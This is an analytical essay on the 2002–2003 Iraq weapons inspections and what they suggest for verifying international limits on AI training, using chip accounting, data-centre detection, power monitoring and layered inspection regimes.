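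Iraq declared that several test flights had exceeded the 150-kilometre limit, but still argued that the missile was legal. The Washington Institute gives a tested range of 183 kilometres, 22 per cent over the limit. UNMOVIC (2005) later explained that the result of a flight test depends partly on conditions on the day, so inspectors need expert judgement as well as measurements when a missile is close to the limit. Blix convened an international panel of experts in February 2003, which concluded that the missile could exceed the limit.

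Iraq began destroying the missiles under supervision on 1 March. By 17 March it had destroyed 72 missiles and 47 warheads, according to a joint statement published by the IAEA (2003). Blix told the Council, "We are not watching the breaking of toothpicks." In June he gave a lower count, 50 of the 75 missiles that Iraq had declared as deployed. The higher figure probably included missiles that were not deployed. When the inspectors left, about half the warheads and 98 per cent of the engines were still intact. The inspectors had not decided whether another missile, the Al Fatah, was legal.

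### What else the inspectors found

UNMOVIC's other discoveries were small. Its inspectors found 14 empty rocket warheads designed for chemical agents, which appeared to date from before 1990, and Iraq then reported four more. The inspectors also found half a litre of a chemical used to make mustard agent, a component of a cluster munition for chemical or biological agents, and aircraft fuel tanks that Iraq had modified for spraying. Iraq said the tanks were for agricultural use.

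Inspectors looked for the mobile biological plants that Curveball had described. They found food-testing laboratories, mobile workshops and large containers of seed-processing equipment. They also used ground-penetrating radar to look for underground factories at several places and found none.

Iraq had declared that in 1991 it destroyed 157 R-400 bombs filled with biological agents. In early 2003 Iraqi workers dug up the site while inspectors watched, and the remains accounted for 104 bombs. UNSCOM had already excavated 24 there, bringing the total to 128. Liquid from two of the bombs tested positive for anthrax. The excavation showed that Iraq had destroyed many of its biological bombs, as it claimed, but could not show how much agent Iraq had made or poured away.

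On 7 March, twelve days before the invasion, the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported to the Security Council on the aluminium tubes and the Niger papers. In his statement, *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, he judged that Iraq had probably not wanted the tubes for centrifuges and was very unlikely to have managed the redesign they would have needed. Iraqi design papers and committee minutes explained the tubes' odd specifications. Before 1987, engineers had measured a few imported rockets and tried to copy them, with little success, and successive committees had then changed the tolerances. The Iraq Survey Group reached much the same conclusion after the invasion.

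ElBaradei also told the Council that the papers on the supposed uranium sale were not authentic. The IAEA had compared them with genuine letters from Niger's government. In its April report, the agency added that the forgery did not prove that Iraq had never looked for uranium.

### The state of the work in March 2003

The IAEA had found "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. It estimated that it could have given the Council credible assurance of this within two to three more months if Iraq kept cooperating, though some uncertainty would have remained. One example was the 32 tonnes of HMX, a powerful explosive with both civilian and nuclear weapons uses, that Iraq said it had used up or moved. Inspectors traced the paperwork and found residues where they expected them, but no technical method could establish how much Iraq had blown up.

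UNMOVIC had also found no evidence of continuing programmes, but it was further from an answer because the list of weapons unaccounted for was as long as when its inspectors arrived. Blix said on 7 March that resolving the main questions would "not take years, nor weeks, but months".

UNMOVIC leaned towards the wrong conclusion about anthrax. Iraq had declared 8,445 litres, but UNSCOM had calculated from unaccounted-for growth medium that Iraq might have made 15,000 to 25,000. UNMOVIC concluded in March that there was a "strong presumption" that Iraq had not destroyed about 10,000 litres (Boese, 2003, *Unfinished Business in Iraq*). The Iraq Survey Group later found no such stock. When Blix presented UNMOVIC's final report in June, he said it was "not justified to jump to the conclusion that something exists" just because inspectors cannot account for it (Blix, 2003, *Notes for the briefing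 of the Security Council*). His own organisation had come close to doing so over anthrax, though in more careful words than governments used.

### Why several governments were not reassured

The American and British governments, supported by Spain, Australia and others, did not accept that the lack of findings made Iraq less dangerous. China, France, Germany and Russia opposed the invasion. The two sides disagreed partly about how much weight to give the inspections.

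One reason for discounting the inspectors' findings was that the IAEA had missed Iraq's nuclear weapons programme before 1991, when its inspectors visited only what Iraq had declared. On 16 March 2003 the US vice-president, Dick Cheney, said on NBC's *Meet the Press* that the IAEA had consistently underestimated or missed what Saddam Hussein was doing, and that he saw no reason to trust it more now. But in 2003 the inspectors could go anywhere without notice and knew the names of most of the scientists, so their earlier failure was a poor guide to how likely they were to fail again.

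Resolution 1441 also left it to Iraq to show that it had disarmed. Iraq delivered a long declaration on 7 December 2002, and both Blix and ElBaradei reported that it contained little new evidence. Iraq was failing that test whatever the inspectors found. Blix did not clear Iraq, and he kept reminding the Council that the missing weapons might exist and that Iraq, with its well-organised bureaucracy, ought to have more records than it had handed over.

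Governments also thought they knew more than the inspectors, but they gave the IAEA little information when it asked for specific leads. They provided more towards the end, though it was still limited. Blix told the Council that he would rather have twice as much good information about sites than twice as many inspectors.

Another argument against waiting was that Iraq might be cooperating only because an army stood on its border. The United States could not keep the army there indefinitely, and the cooperation might end when the troops went home. This was a reason to doubt that inspections would keep working for years, but it was not evidence that Iraq had weapons in March 2003.

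Some officials treated the lack of findings as a sign of guilt. In January 2003 the US defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, said that the inspectors' failure to find new evidence could itself be evidence that Iraq was not cooperating.

### How far an empty search should change a belief

The odds rule that applied to the fruitless searches before 1991 also works for probabilities. Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that weapons exist, and *d* the chance that the search would find them. If inspectors never "find" weapons that are not there:

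P(weapons | nothing found) = *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

The figures below are illustrative, and nobody measured either quantity for Iraq. They start from a belief of 90 per cent, roughly what a confident but not certain government might hold.

| Chance that the search would have found weapons (*d*) | Belief that weapons exist after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 0%, because Iraq is assumed to hide everything successfully | 90% |
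| 50% | 82% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 95% | 31% |

Counting countries makes the 80 per cent row easier to follow. Imagine 1,000 countries that all look like Iraq, of which 900 have weapons and 100 do not. A search with an 80 per cent chance of success finds weapons in 720 of the 900 and misses them in 180. Inspectors therefore find nothing in 280 countries, and 180 of those, or 64 per cent, have weapons.

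A confident government could reason correctly and still be fairly confident after quite a good search found nothing. One that started at 99 per cent would still be at 83 per cent after a search with a 95 per cent chance of finding weapons if they existed. But a government that stayed at 90 per cent because it took the empty search only as a sign of good hiding would in effect be setting *d* at zero. Few people would have accepted that figure in November 2002, when the same governments were voting to send the inspectors back.

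The chance of success also depended on what inspectors were looking for. A uranium enrichment plant needs a large building, a great deal of electricity, special machines and hundreds of trained people, and the IAEA was checking for all of these. Less than a third of the old centrifuge staff still worked for the company that had succeeded their group. By contrast, a few thousand litres of anthrax would fit in a tanker truck. If *d* was 95 per cent for an enrichment plant and 50 per cent for the anthrax, someone who had been 90 per cent sure that each existed should have been 31 per cent sure of the plant and 82 per cent sure of the anthrax after four months of inspections. The inspections had weakened the nuclear charge most, and that charge was the main reason Iraq seemed dangerous.

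### What the Iraq Survey Group found

The invading army brought a special unit that searched one suspected site after another for the weapons and found no stocks. In May 2003 the United States replaced the unit with the Iraq Survey Group, which had about 1,600 people, including British and Australian staff. *Finding the Truth*, by Charles Duelfer, describes the work. Duelfer, a former deputy head of UNSCOM, took over the search in January 2004 from David Kay, who had left after concluding that there was no stockpile.

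The group started with a list of more than 500 suspected sites, many of which looters reached first. Iraqis also offered tips about hidden weapons, often to get a reward, but the tips were almost never useful. The investigators learned more from captured documents and hundreds of interviews, including months of conversations between Saddam and the FBI agent George Piro.

Duelfer told the US Senate in October 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles and ended its nuclear weapons programme after the 1991 war (Kerr 2004, *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*). His group also assessed what Iraq could have done if sanctions had ended.

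| Field | What existed in 2003 | What Iraq had kept |
|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear** | No attempt to rebuild the programme after 1991 | Some of the old scientists, in jobs that preserved their skills, though the overall ability to restart had steadily declined |
| **Biological** | No stockpile and no mobile plants | Enough equipment and knowledge to restart a basic programme within weeks or months, but no sign of a plan to do so |
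| **Chemical** | A small number of old, abandoned munitions and no sign of new production | The ability to make mustard agent within months and nerve agent within a year or two |
| **Missiles** | Missiles that exceeded the permitted range | Designs for missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 kilometres, none of them in production |

The missile judgement in the October 2002 estimate was broadly right, and *Case Study* calls it "just about the only thing" that the agencies got right.

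The group also concluded that Saddam meant to restart some programmes once sanctions collapsed, beginning with missiles and battlefield chemical weapons. Duelfer's team based this partly on how Saddam spent Iraq's oil income. From the late 1990s Iraq earned more from UN-supervised oil sales, and he used some of the extra money to rebuild the state's weapons factories and raise its engineers' salaries. Senior officials also told the team that they had all expected the programmes to resume.

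This finding is less certain than those about stockpiles. Factories that make lawful short-range missiles also need money, and the officials were describing what they thought Saddam wanted. Nobody found an order or a plan. Duelfer writes that analysts "should not expect to find any", because Saddam left sensitive decisions unrecorded and his subordinates survived by guessing his wishes. That may well be true of Saddam's government, but it means that missing evidence can't count against the theory, as with the prewar belief that Iraq was hiding everything. However, Duelfer had interviewed the people concerned, and his claim was about what Saddam would have done later, not about weapons that troops would find on arrival.

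Even an occupying army could not search Iraq completely. Duelfer told senators that he could not rule out a slim chance that some old weapons remained hidden or had left the country, RFE/RL reported. American troops did come across roughly 5,000 old chemical shells, warheads and bombs between 2004 and 2011, according to a 2014 New York Times investigation by C. J. Chivers. Iraq had made all of them before 1991, and they were not part of an active programme. Many were corroded, but some still injured the soldiers who handled them. The Survey Group had missed most of these munitions despite having unlimited access and many prisoners to question.

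### Whether the inspections had worked

After the invasion, UNMOVIC argued in its history of the programmes that monitoring had been "instrumental in preventing a resumption of proscribed activities". Its best evidence concerned missiles. Iraq had secretly worked on forbidden missile projects in 1992 and 1993 and halted them once monitoring was fully in place. It resumed such work between 1999 and 2002, when no inspectors were in the country. Hussein Kamel and other senior Iraqis had also said that the inspections deterred them.

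Inspections did not stop all of Iraq's forbidden missile work in the 1990s. UNSCOM discovered that Iraq had started secret projects based on the SA-2 while inspectors were in the country, and that it had tried after 1991 to develop pumps for a forbidden missile. More importantly, Iraq did not resume its chemical, biological or nuclear programmes in the four years without inspectors. If the inspectors' presence had been the main restraint, those programmes should have restarted along with the missile work. Other things probably restrained Iraq too. Saddam's first priority was to get rid of sanctions, and discovery would have ruined his chances. Skilled staff had left, and machinery had decayed. The possibility of inspectors returning could also have deterred him, but so could the threat of an American attack.

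Inspections had removed much of what Iraq would have needed to restart its weapons programmes. UNSCOM destroyed large stocks of chemical agent and the plant at Al Hakam, and the IAEA dismantled the enrichment programme. This would have made a restart slower and easier to detect, even if the inspectors' presence did not change what Saddam wanted.

Nathan Busch and Joseph Pilat, two American specialists in weapons proliferation, argue that the inspectors could not have certified that Iraq had no banned weapons. After 2003, many people came to believe that the inspectors had correctly verified this and that governments had simply ignored them. Busch and Pilat think this belief overstates what inspections can do and how much confidence they can give.

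The record supports them on chemical and biological weapons. UNMOVIC never told the Council that Iraq was disarmed, and in March 2003 it presumed that thousands of litres of anthrax had survived. A few more months would have produced more interviews, but not the records that Iraq had burned in 1991. Blix doubted that interviews with people living under a dictatorship could settle much. Their warning has less force on the nuclear question, because the IAEA was close to giving an assurance and had stated how much longer it needed.

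Their argument also does not excuse the governments that discounted the inspections. Inspectors could not prove that the weapons were gone, but they had tested specific claims about the tubes, the uranium and the mobile plants and found nothing to support any of them. A government that accepted that certainty was impossible could still have been much less sure of its case in March 2003 than in October 2002.

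### Going to war without clear evidence

In *Known Unknowns* (2014), political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro explain why a powerful state might attack even if it knows its evidence is weak. They start from the fear of a sudden shift in power. A country that acquires nuclear weapons becomes far harder to coerce or attack, so a stronger rival may prefer to fight before that happens.

In their model, there would be no war if the stronger state could see every weapons programme as it began. The weaker state would not try to arm, because it would know that an attack would come before it succeeded. But when programmes can be hidden, a promise to attack only on proof would tempt the weaker state to arm in secret and reveal the finished weapon. The stronger state knows this, so it may attack on suspicion, and it will sometimes attack a country that is not arming.

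A simplified version of the stronger state's choice shows why proof may not matter. Let *p* be the probability that the other country is arming, *L* the loss if it succeeds, and *C* the cost of a war to prevent it. If the war would certainly work, the state gains by attacking when:

*p* × *L* > *C*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *L* is 100 and *C* is 25. The state would attack whenever it put the probability above 25 per cent. The best search in the table above left that probability at 31 per cent, so it would not have prevented the war, though it would have if *C* were 50. The lower a state expects *C* to be, the less evidence it needs to start a war, and the more likely it is to attack an innocent country. Debs and Monteiro apply this argument to 2003, when the United States was much stronger than Iraq and expected a quick victory.

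Their theory fits some of the history. It explains why the burden of proof fell on Iraq, and why inspectors' findings about the present might not satisfy a government worried about the future. Even if Iraq had no weapons in 2003, it could have sought them by 2010, and the Iraq Survey Group thought it still wanted them.

It explains the timing less well. The American agencies did not expect an Iraqi nuclear weapon before 2007 unless Iraq obtained the nuclear material abroad, so waiting three months for the IAEA to finish would have carried little risk of a sudden shift in power. Chemical weapons and short-range missiles could not have produced such a shift. American leaders also presented the weapons to the public as a fact rather than a moderate probability, which suggests that they either believed this or doubted that an honest account of the odds would win support for a war.

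Leaders also have to estimate *C* before they fight, and in 2003 they estimated it badly.

### The cost of the false accusation

In 2011 Amy Hagopian and colleagues surveyed 2,000 households across Iraq and asked about every death in the family since 2001. They published the results in PLOS Medicine in 2013 as *Mortality in Iraq Associated with the 2003–2011 War and Occupation*. They estimated that about 405,000 more people had died between the invasion and mid-2011 than would have died at the prewar rate. They attributed more than 60 per cent of these deaths directly to violence and most of the rest to indirect causes, such as the collapse of health care and other services.

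The survey was small for a whole country, and its range of uncertainty ran from 48,000 to 751,000. Iraq Body Count, a British-based project that records individual deaths from press reports and official figures, documented more than 110,000 civilian deaths from violence between 2003 and 2011. Its count leaves out deaths that nobody reported. Nearly 4,500 American troops also died in that period.

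The intelligence failure was only one cause of these deaths. The American government had other reasons for wanting Saddam gone and might have invaded with a weaker case, and much of the killing came from the insurgency and civil war that followed. But the false accusation was the main public justification for the war.

It also made later warnings harder to believe. Duelfer wrote that the mistaken assessments had greatly damaged the credibility of the intelligence agencies and of the United States. He insisted on publishing his group's report for Iraqis and everyone else to read, despite objections from parts of the American government, because he thought readers who could not check the evidence would never stop doubting the conclusions.

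## Checking a limit on large AI training runs by counting chips

Training one of the largest AI models keeps many thousands of specialised chips busy for months. Inspectors could therefore check a limit on such training by counting chips, as UNSCOM counted missiles in Iraq. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation, and could carry it out only under monitoring. A jointly run secretariat would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and ask for access to a site if the evidence suggested a breach.

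Such an agreement would warn each side of what the other was building but would not cap how far either could go. How hard it would be to check depends on the threshold, which negotiators would probably set in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations in a training run. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposals that would ban training above a fixed level. The levels range from 10²⁴ FLOP to 10²⁷, a thousand times more.

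### What inspectors could observe

New chips would be the easiest to track, because few factories make them and inspectors could record every chip as it left. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) counts fewer than 20 factories that make leading AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits.

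Inspectors could find chips that companies have already bought by looking for the buildings that house them. A data centre with 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, draws about 10 megawatts day and night. It also needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on a building of that size. Inspectors can also use satellite images to check what owners say. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* finds that images of two large sites, in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, do not match the companies' announcements.

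Inspectors could also talk to staff. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI lists 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google lists 1,254 to Gemini. These lists probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centres. But a large staff does not guarantee a leak. Iraq's nuclear programme employed about 27,000 people, and foreign intelligence services still missed most of it before 1991. As AI systems take over more research and engineering, fewer people will need to know about a secret training run.

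### The chip balance

Koopmanschap and Barten use public estimates to draw up something close to a material balance for the world's AI chips.

| | Millions of "chips" |
|---|---|
| **World total** | 20.2 |
| **Traced to a named company** | 15.7 |
| **Attributed to Chinese companies as a group** | 1.12 |
| **Other owners, some known and some not** | 3.36 |

The last two rows add up to a remainder of about 4.5 million. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of it, leaving "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. They give no calculation for that figure, so it is a rough guess.

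The table's figures come from the research group Epoch AI and match its estimates of computing power, measured in H100-equivalents, not of physical chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. It puts China's share at just over 5 per cent, or a little over 1 million.

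An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, measured in low-precision operations per second. One Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3. A million missing H100-equivalents could therefore be about 435,000 TPUv7s or a much larger number of older chips. The unit helps estimate how much training someone could do, but an inspector checking a storeroom would need a list of chips by model and serial number.

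Tracing a chip to its owner does not reveal where it is or who uses it. Epoch AI has identified the buildings housing only about 15 per cent of the total, or 3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as the cloud company's property, although OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use.

A remainder of a million H100-equivalents would fill ten data centres of 100,000 each, but the estimates are too uncertain to show whether it exists. For Google's own chips alone, Epoch AI gives a range of 3.1 million to 4.5 million, a spread wider than the supposed remainder. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the million as an approximate upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, which would hold only if the cheat used no chips with known owners. As with Iraq's chemical bombs, a country could have hidden more than the balance shows as missing.

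Smuggling can cause large errors in a chip count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total. Most of these chips were presumably first sold lawfully to buyers outside China, so a balance based on sales would list them under the wrong owner.

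Investigators have found some of this trade by comparing records, as UNSCOM did with Iraq's suppliers. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Trade statistics can disagree for innocent reasons, but this gap fits other evidence of smuggling. C4ADS (2026), an American research group, used Chinese procurement records to identify at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips that universities and research institutes had bought in about six months. That count is tiny compared with Epoch AI's estimate, but it is based on the buyers' own records.

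### How chips differ from growth medium

In both cases, a few foreign suppliers sold a specialised product in bulk and kept records that the buyer could not alter. But UNSCOM could draw a strong conclusion from its balance because Iraq's hospitals needed so little growth medium. Lawful demand for AI chips has no such limit. The "other owners" in the chip balance include small cloud companies, national computing projects and scientific laboratories, most of which probably have nothing to hide.

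UNSCOM was also investigating only one country, while the chip balance covers the whole world. A remainder of a million chips does not show whether the missing chips are in China, the United States or somewhere else. Inspectors would need a separate balance for each country, recording every resale and shipment between countries.

Chips can be reused after each job, unlike growth medium, which spoils or gets used up by bacteria. An owner can therefore show chips to an inspector and later move them to another site. Chips also become more useful as training methods improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that these methods become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. A stock of unaccounted-for chips that seemed harmless when countries signed an agreement could be enough to train a dangerous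 model a few years later.

### How small a facility can hide

The table below combines Koopmanschap and Barten's judgements about detection with a calculation of how much computation each facility could do in about five months. The calculation assumes, as does *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026), that an H100 can perform 1,979 trillion low-precision operations a second and that training uses 40 per cent of this capacity.

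| H100-equivalents | Training possible in five months | Outward signs | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100,000** | 10²⁷ FLOP | About 100 megawatts of power and very large cooling plant | Difficult to conceal, though inspectors could not rule it out |
| **10,000** | 10²⁶ FLOP | About 10 megawatts and cooling towers or large chillers | Mostly detectable if nobody hides it, but not if somebody does |
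| **1,000** | 10²⁵ FLOP | About 1 megawatt and chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | Much lower |
| **100** | 10²⁴ FLOP | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Very low from outside |

These are qualitative judgements, not measured probabilities. The 10-megawatt boundary is based mainly on a single test by the researcher Joshua Clymer. Clymer's program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better. Even so, satellites might be enough to enforce the highest proposed threshold but would be almost useless for enforcing the lowest.

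A government could also split a large training run among small sites. Developers used to put all the chips for a run in one place because they had to exchange results constantly. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for a while and then combine its changes with those from other sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each, which together equal one with 100,000. They think a government could probably hide each of the 20, and would accept a 30 per cent cost increase to do so. They therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret buildings.

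Parshall is more optimistic about finding small sites through the electricity grid. He considers sites of only 16 H100s, the largest cluster that one draft treaty would leave unregistered. Each site uses about as much power as 20 American homes and runs all night, when most businesses are closed, so one with its own electricity meter would stand out. A careful cheat would hide the site behind the meter of a business that uses at least five times as much power, and Parshall estimates that the United States has about 235,000 such places.

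A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, spread over two years, would need about 131 of these sites. If inspectors visit *n* of *N* possible places at random, and *k* of them hide chips, the chance of finding at least one is roughly:

1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)ᵏ

With 5,300 visits over the two years, this comes to:

1 − (1 − 5,300 ÷ 235,000)¹³¹ ≈ 95%

That is about 2,650 inspections a year. If inspectors must also search much larger businesses, the number rises to about 6,700. UNMOVIC and the IAEA together carried out inspections in Iraq at a rate of about 3,200 a year. Splitting the run into more pieces makes each piece harder to see, but it also gives inspectors more chances to find one. A smaller run is harder to catch because it needs fewer sites. At 10²⁵ FLOP the cheat needs only 13, and inspectors would have to carry out about 24,000 inspections a year.

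Parshall assumes trustworthy meters, no private generators and inspectors who always recognise hidden chips when they visit. These assumptions suit a government looking for lawbreakers on its own territory. But a cheating government could falsify the meter readings or put the chips on a military base with its own power supply. Inspectors might also find the first site only near the end of the two years, when the model was almost finished. Daley points out that if the other side detects a model only after it has been trained and copied, it learns about the model without having had any warning.

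### Layers of checking

Finding every chip would not be enough, because a country could also cheat with chips it had declared. A secret run on 100,000 of Google's 5 million H100-equivalents would use only 2 per cent of them. Inspectors would therefore have to check three things: that declared work is what the owner claims, that declared data centres do no other large-scale work, and that no large hidden data centres exist. Baker and colleagues warn that a cheat will exploit the weakest of these checks. They propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all three.

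| Layer | How it would work | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| **Security features inside chips** | Each chip keeps a signed record of the work it does | Existing features are probably too weak to resist a government |
| **Taps on the network** | Devices sample the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| **Sensors** | Power meters and similar devices show whether declared work accounts for all the activity | Inspectors could add them to existing chips, but the methods are unfinished and imprecise |
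| **Whistleblower programmes** | Staff report violations in confidence | Available soon, with uncertain results |
| **Interviews** | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Available soon, with uncertain results |
| **National intelligence** | Each country spies on the other, as it does now | In use, with uncertain results |

The technical layers would take years of work. Security researchers have repeatedly broken the protections in leading companies' chips, and manufacturers usually cannot repair these flaws after a chip leaves the factory. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion. Separate sensors avoid that expense, but at a company as large as Google, a measurement error of a few per cent could conceal a very large training run.

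In later research on sensors, which Parshall cites, Tom Kimpson, Mauricio Baker and Emlyn Graham found in 2026 that changes in a data centre's power use over time can show whether it is training a model or running a finished one. Scher and Thiergart doubted that power measurements alone would work against a government trying to disguise its activity.

Scher and Thiergart also describe a simpler system that could start almost at once if countries allowed it. Each country would declare its data centres, inspectors would count a random sample of the chips, and cameras would show if anyone moved them. Remote checks would be less intrusive. A chip could answer signals from servers at known places, and because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply would prove that the chip was nearby. But a government that extracted the chip's secret digital key could make another device answer in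 its place. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought a secure version was at least two years away. The 2026 *Summary* from MIRI, the institute where they work, still describes current protections as too weak to stop a well-resourced attacker.

Several layers are better than one only if they fail for different reasons. If three independent layers each had a 50% chance of missing a violation, all three would miss it one time in eight. But a government that chose a small, loyal staff and kept them away from outsiders could defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews. Iraq similarly had officials sit in on interviews with scientists.

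### Proving compliance without revealing other secrets

To check that a training run stayed below the threshold, inspectors might need to know how many chips a company has, how it connects them and how it uses them. The same information could reveal which data centres do military work and how quickly the inspected country could expand its AI programme. Coe and Vaynman found this trade-off in arms control generally. Daley's answer, which he calls "filterability", is that monitoring should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and that the inspected country should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on.

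Baker and colleagues describe one way to do this. The inspecting country supplies a small computer centre and guards its machines, so that it can trust the results. The inspected country controls the surrounding building and all communications, so that it can see what leaves. The inspected country loads its confidential code and data onto the machines, which repeat randomly chosen parts of the declared training run and output only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail". To guard against hidden devices, both countries would approve the designs of monitoring equipment and take apart a random sample. UNSCOM had no comparable safeguard for the relay stations where, according to the Washington Post, American technicians hid antennas.

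A filter of this kind limits how much information leaves, but not what the other side can work out from it. A daily pass-or-fail result carries at most 365 bits in a year, far too few to copy a model. But the timing of the tests could show when a company starts and finishes its experiments, and an intelligence agency could combine this with satellite pictures and job advertisements. AI makes such inferences easier. Daley argues that better analysis helps to catch cheats but can also make agreement harder, because it gives the inspected country more reason to withhold data. He accepts that it "remains conjecture" whether filterability would work against a government.

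### The objection from consent

Iraq accepted inspections as a defeated country, under sanctions and later the threat of invasion. Nobody could force inspections on the United States or China this way, because both have nuclear weapons and a veto in the Security Council. Either could refuse access or leave the agreement. Inspectors counting AI chips would almost certainly have fewer rights than UNSCOM had, and even UNSCOM's rights were not enough to resolve all the questions about Iraq's weapons declarations.

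This objection rules out copying the inspection system imposed on Iraq, but not verification by consent. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were and let in inspectors, with host-country officials escorting them throughout. Compulsion also got inspectors into sites in Iraq without producing honest declarations. A country that joins an agreement because it wants the benefits has more reason to keep good records and show them.

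Governments that accept inspections in principle can still fail to agree over small differences. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so each side had to make a political choice about how much doubt to accept. They also disagreed about procedures and wording. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to check. Negotiators on AI could make a similar compromise by covering only very large training runs, though that limit would become less useful every year as training methods improved.

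Daley's agreement also depends on both countries wanting warning more than secrecy. He thinks this is plausible if neither expects a short lead to last. If one believes that being first would bring a permanent advantage, it has little reason to join. The United States may be more tempted than China to stay out, because five American companies own over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The United States would also have far more chips to open to inspection.

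A country that refused access under such an agreement would at least alert the other side that something might be wrong. But refusals are hard to interpret. When Iraq kept UNSCOM out of a Ba'ath Party headquarters in 1998, it was apparently protecting Saddam Hussein rather than hiding weapons.

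## Checking limits on what AI systems can do or are used for

A limit on training runs doesn't restrict how a country uses the models it already has. Negotiators might therefore want to ban a capability, such as breaking the encryption that protects banks, or a use, such as running a permitted model to plan cyberattacks. Inspectors would find either ban harder to check than a limit on computation. They can count chips and measure electricity, but a data centre looks the same from outside whether its models are repairing software or attacking it.

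### Telling forbidden uses from permitted ones

In 2023 the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compared 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, from ships to drones. They asked how easily an outsider can tell each technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and civilian industry use it. The harder the uses are to tell apart, the more closely inspectors have to look. Letting them look is riskier for a country that uses the technology widely, because inspectors who come to check one use will see many others.

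How hard a limit is to check can change over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on long-range missiles, largely because Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as the missiles. The Americans wanted to inspect both kinds of rocket, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in underground silos, while the larger space rockets still took off from well-known sites above ground. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

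Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are harder to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. But the technology has few uses, so an inspector at an enrichment plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe think this helps explain why so many states accepted IAEA inspections.

They expect negotiations to fail when a technology is widely used and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. They put five technologies in this group, including cyber weapons, drones and modern biotechnology. Only biotechnology has an arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no standing inspection system. Daley adds that ordinary politics, including disputes over commercial secrets and export controls, was also an obstacle to creating one.

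The table applies the two questions to AI. Daley places training clusters, the large groups of linked chips used to train models, between missiles and biotechnology. Model weights do worse than clusters on both questions.

| | Can an outsider tell forbidden use from permitted use? | How widely do countries use it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Long-range missiles** | Yes, since about 1970, from silos and launch sites | Narrowly, for nuclear forces and space launches |
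| **Biotechnology** | Rarely, because a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological agent | Throughout medicine, food and farming |
| **Training clusters** | In part: the cluster is visible, but not what it is training | For research, commercial products, intelligence and military work, often on the same chips |
| **Model weights** | No, because one file can serve every use | Potentially wherever people use software |

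Vaynman and Volpe expect arms control to fail for AI for these reasons. Their evidence is weaker here than for rockets, because they studied only weapons and the vehicles that carry them. They left out technologies that only improve other weapons, which is what much of military AI does. Their forecast also treats AI as a single technology, although a computing cluster is much easier to inspect than a model file.

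They suggest that governments limit behaviour instead of capabilities. For example, an agreement could forbid AI attacks on power grids, which the victim could observe. They acknowledge that, as a drawback, other countries could respond only after the damage.

### A fermentation plant and a file of weights

Even a fermentation plant gives inspectors much more to work with than a file of weights does. Take an invented model made of a trillion numbers, each stored in two bytes. The file takes up two terabytes, which fits on one hard disk. Over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second, copying it takes:

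(2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits per byte) ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes

| | Fermentation plant | File of weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Size** | Buildings, vessels and ventilation that a satellite or visitor can see | One hard disk |
| **Copying** | Bacteria multiply freely, but a second plant needs new equipment and construction | An exact copy in under half an hour |
| **Imports** | Growth medium, fermenters, dryers and filling machines | None for the file, though running it takes chips |
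| **Residue** | Spores and DNA that can survive for years in waste and scrap | Computer logs, which the operator can erase |
| **Staff** | Microbiologists, engineers and maintenance workers | A few people, and fewer as AI systems take over the work |
| **Time to convert** | Weeks or months | Seconds for a new instruction, longer for fine-tuning |

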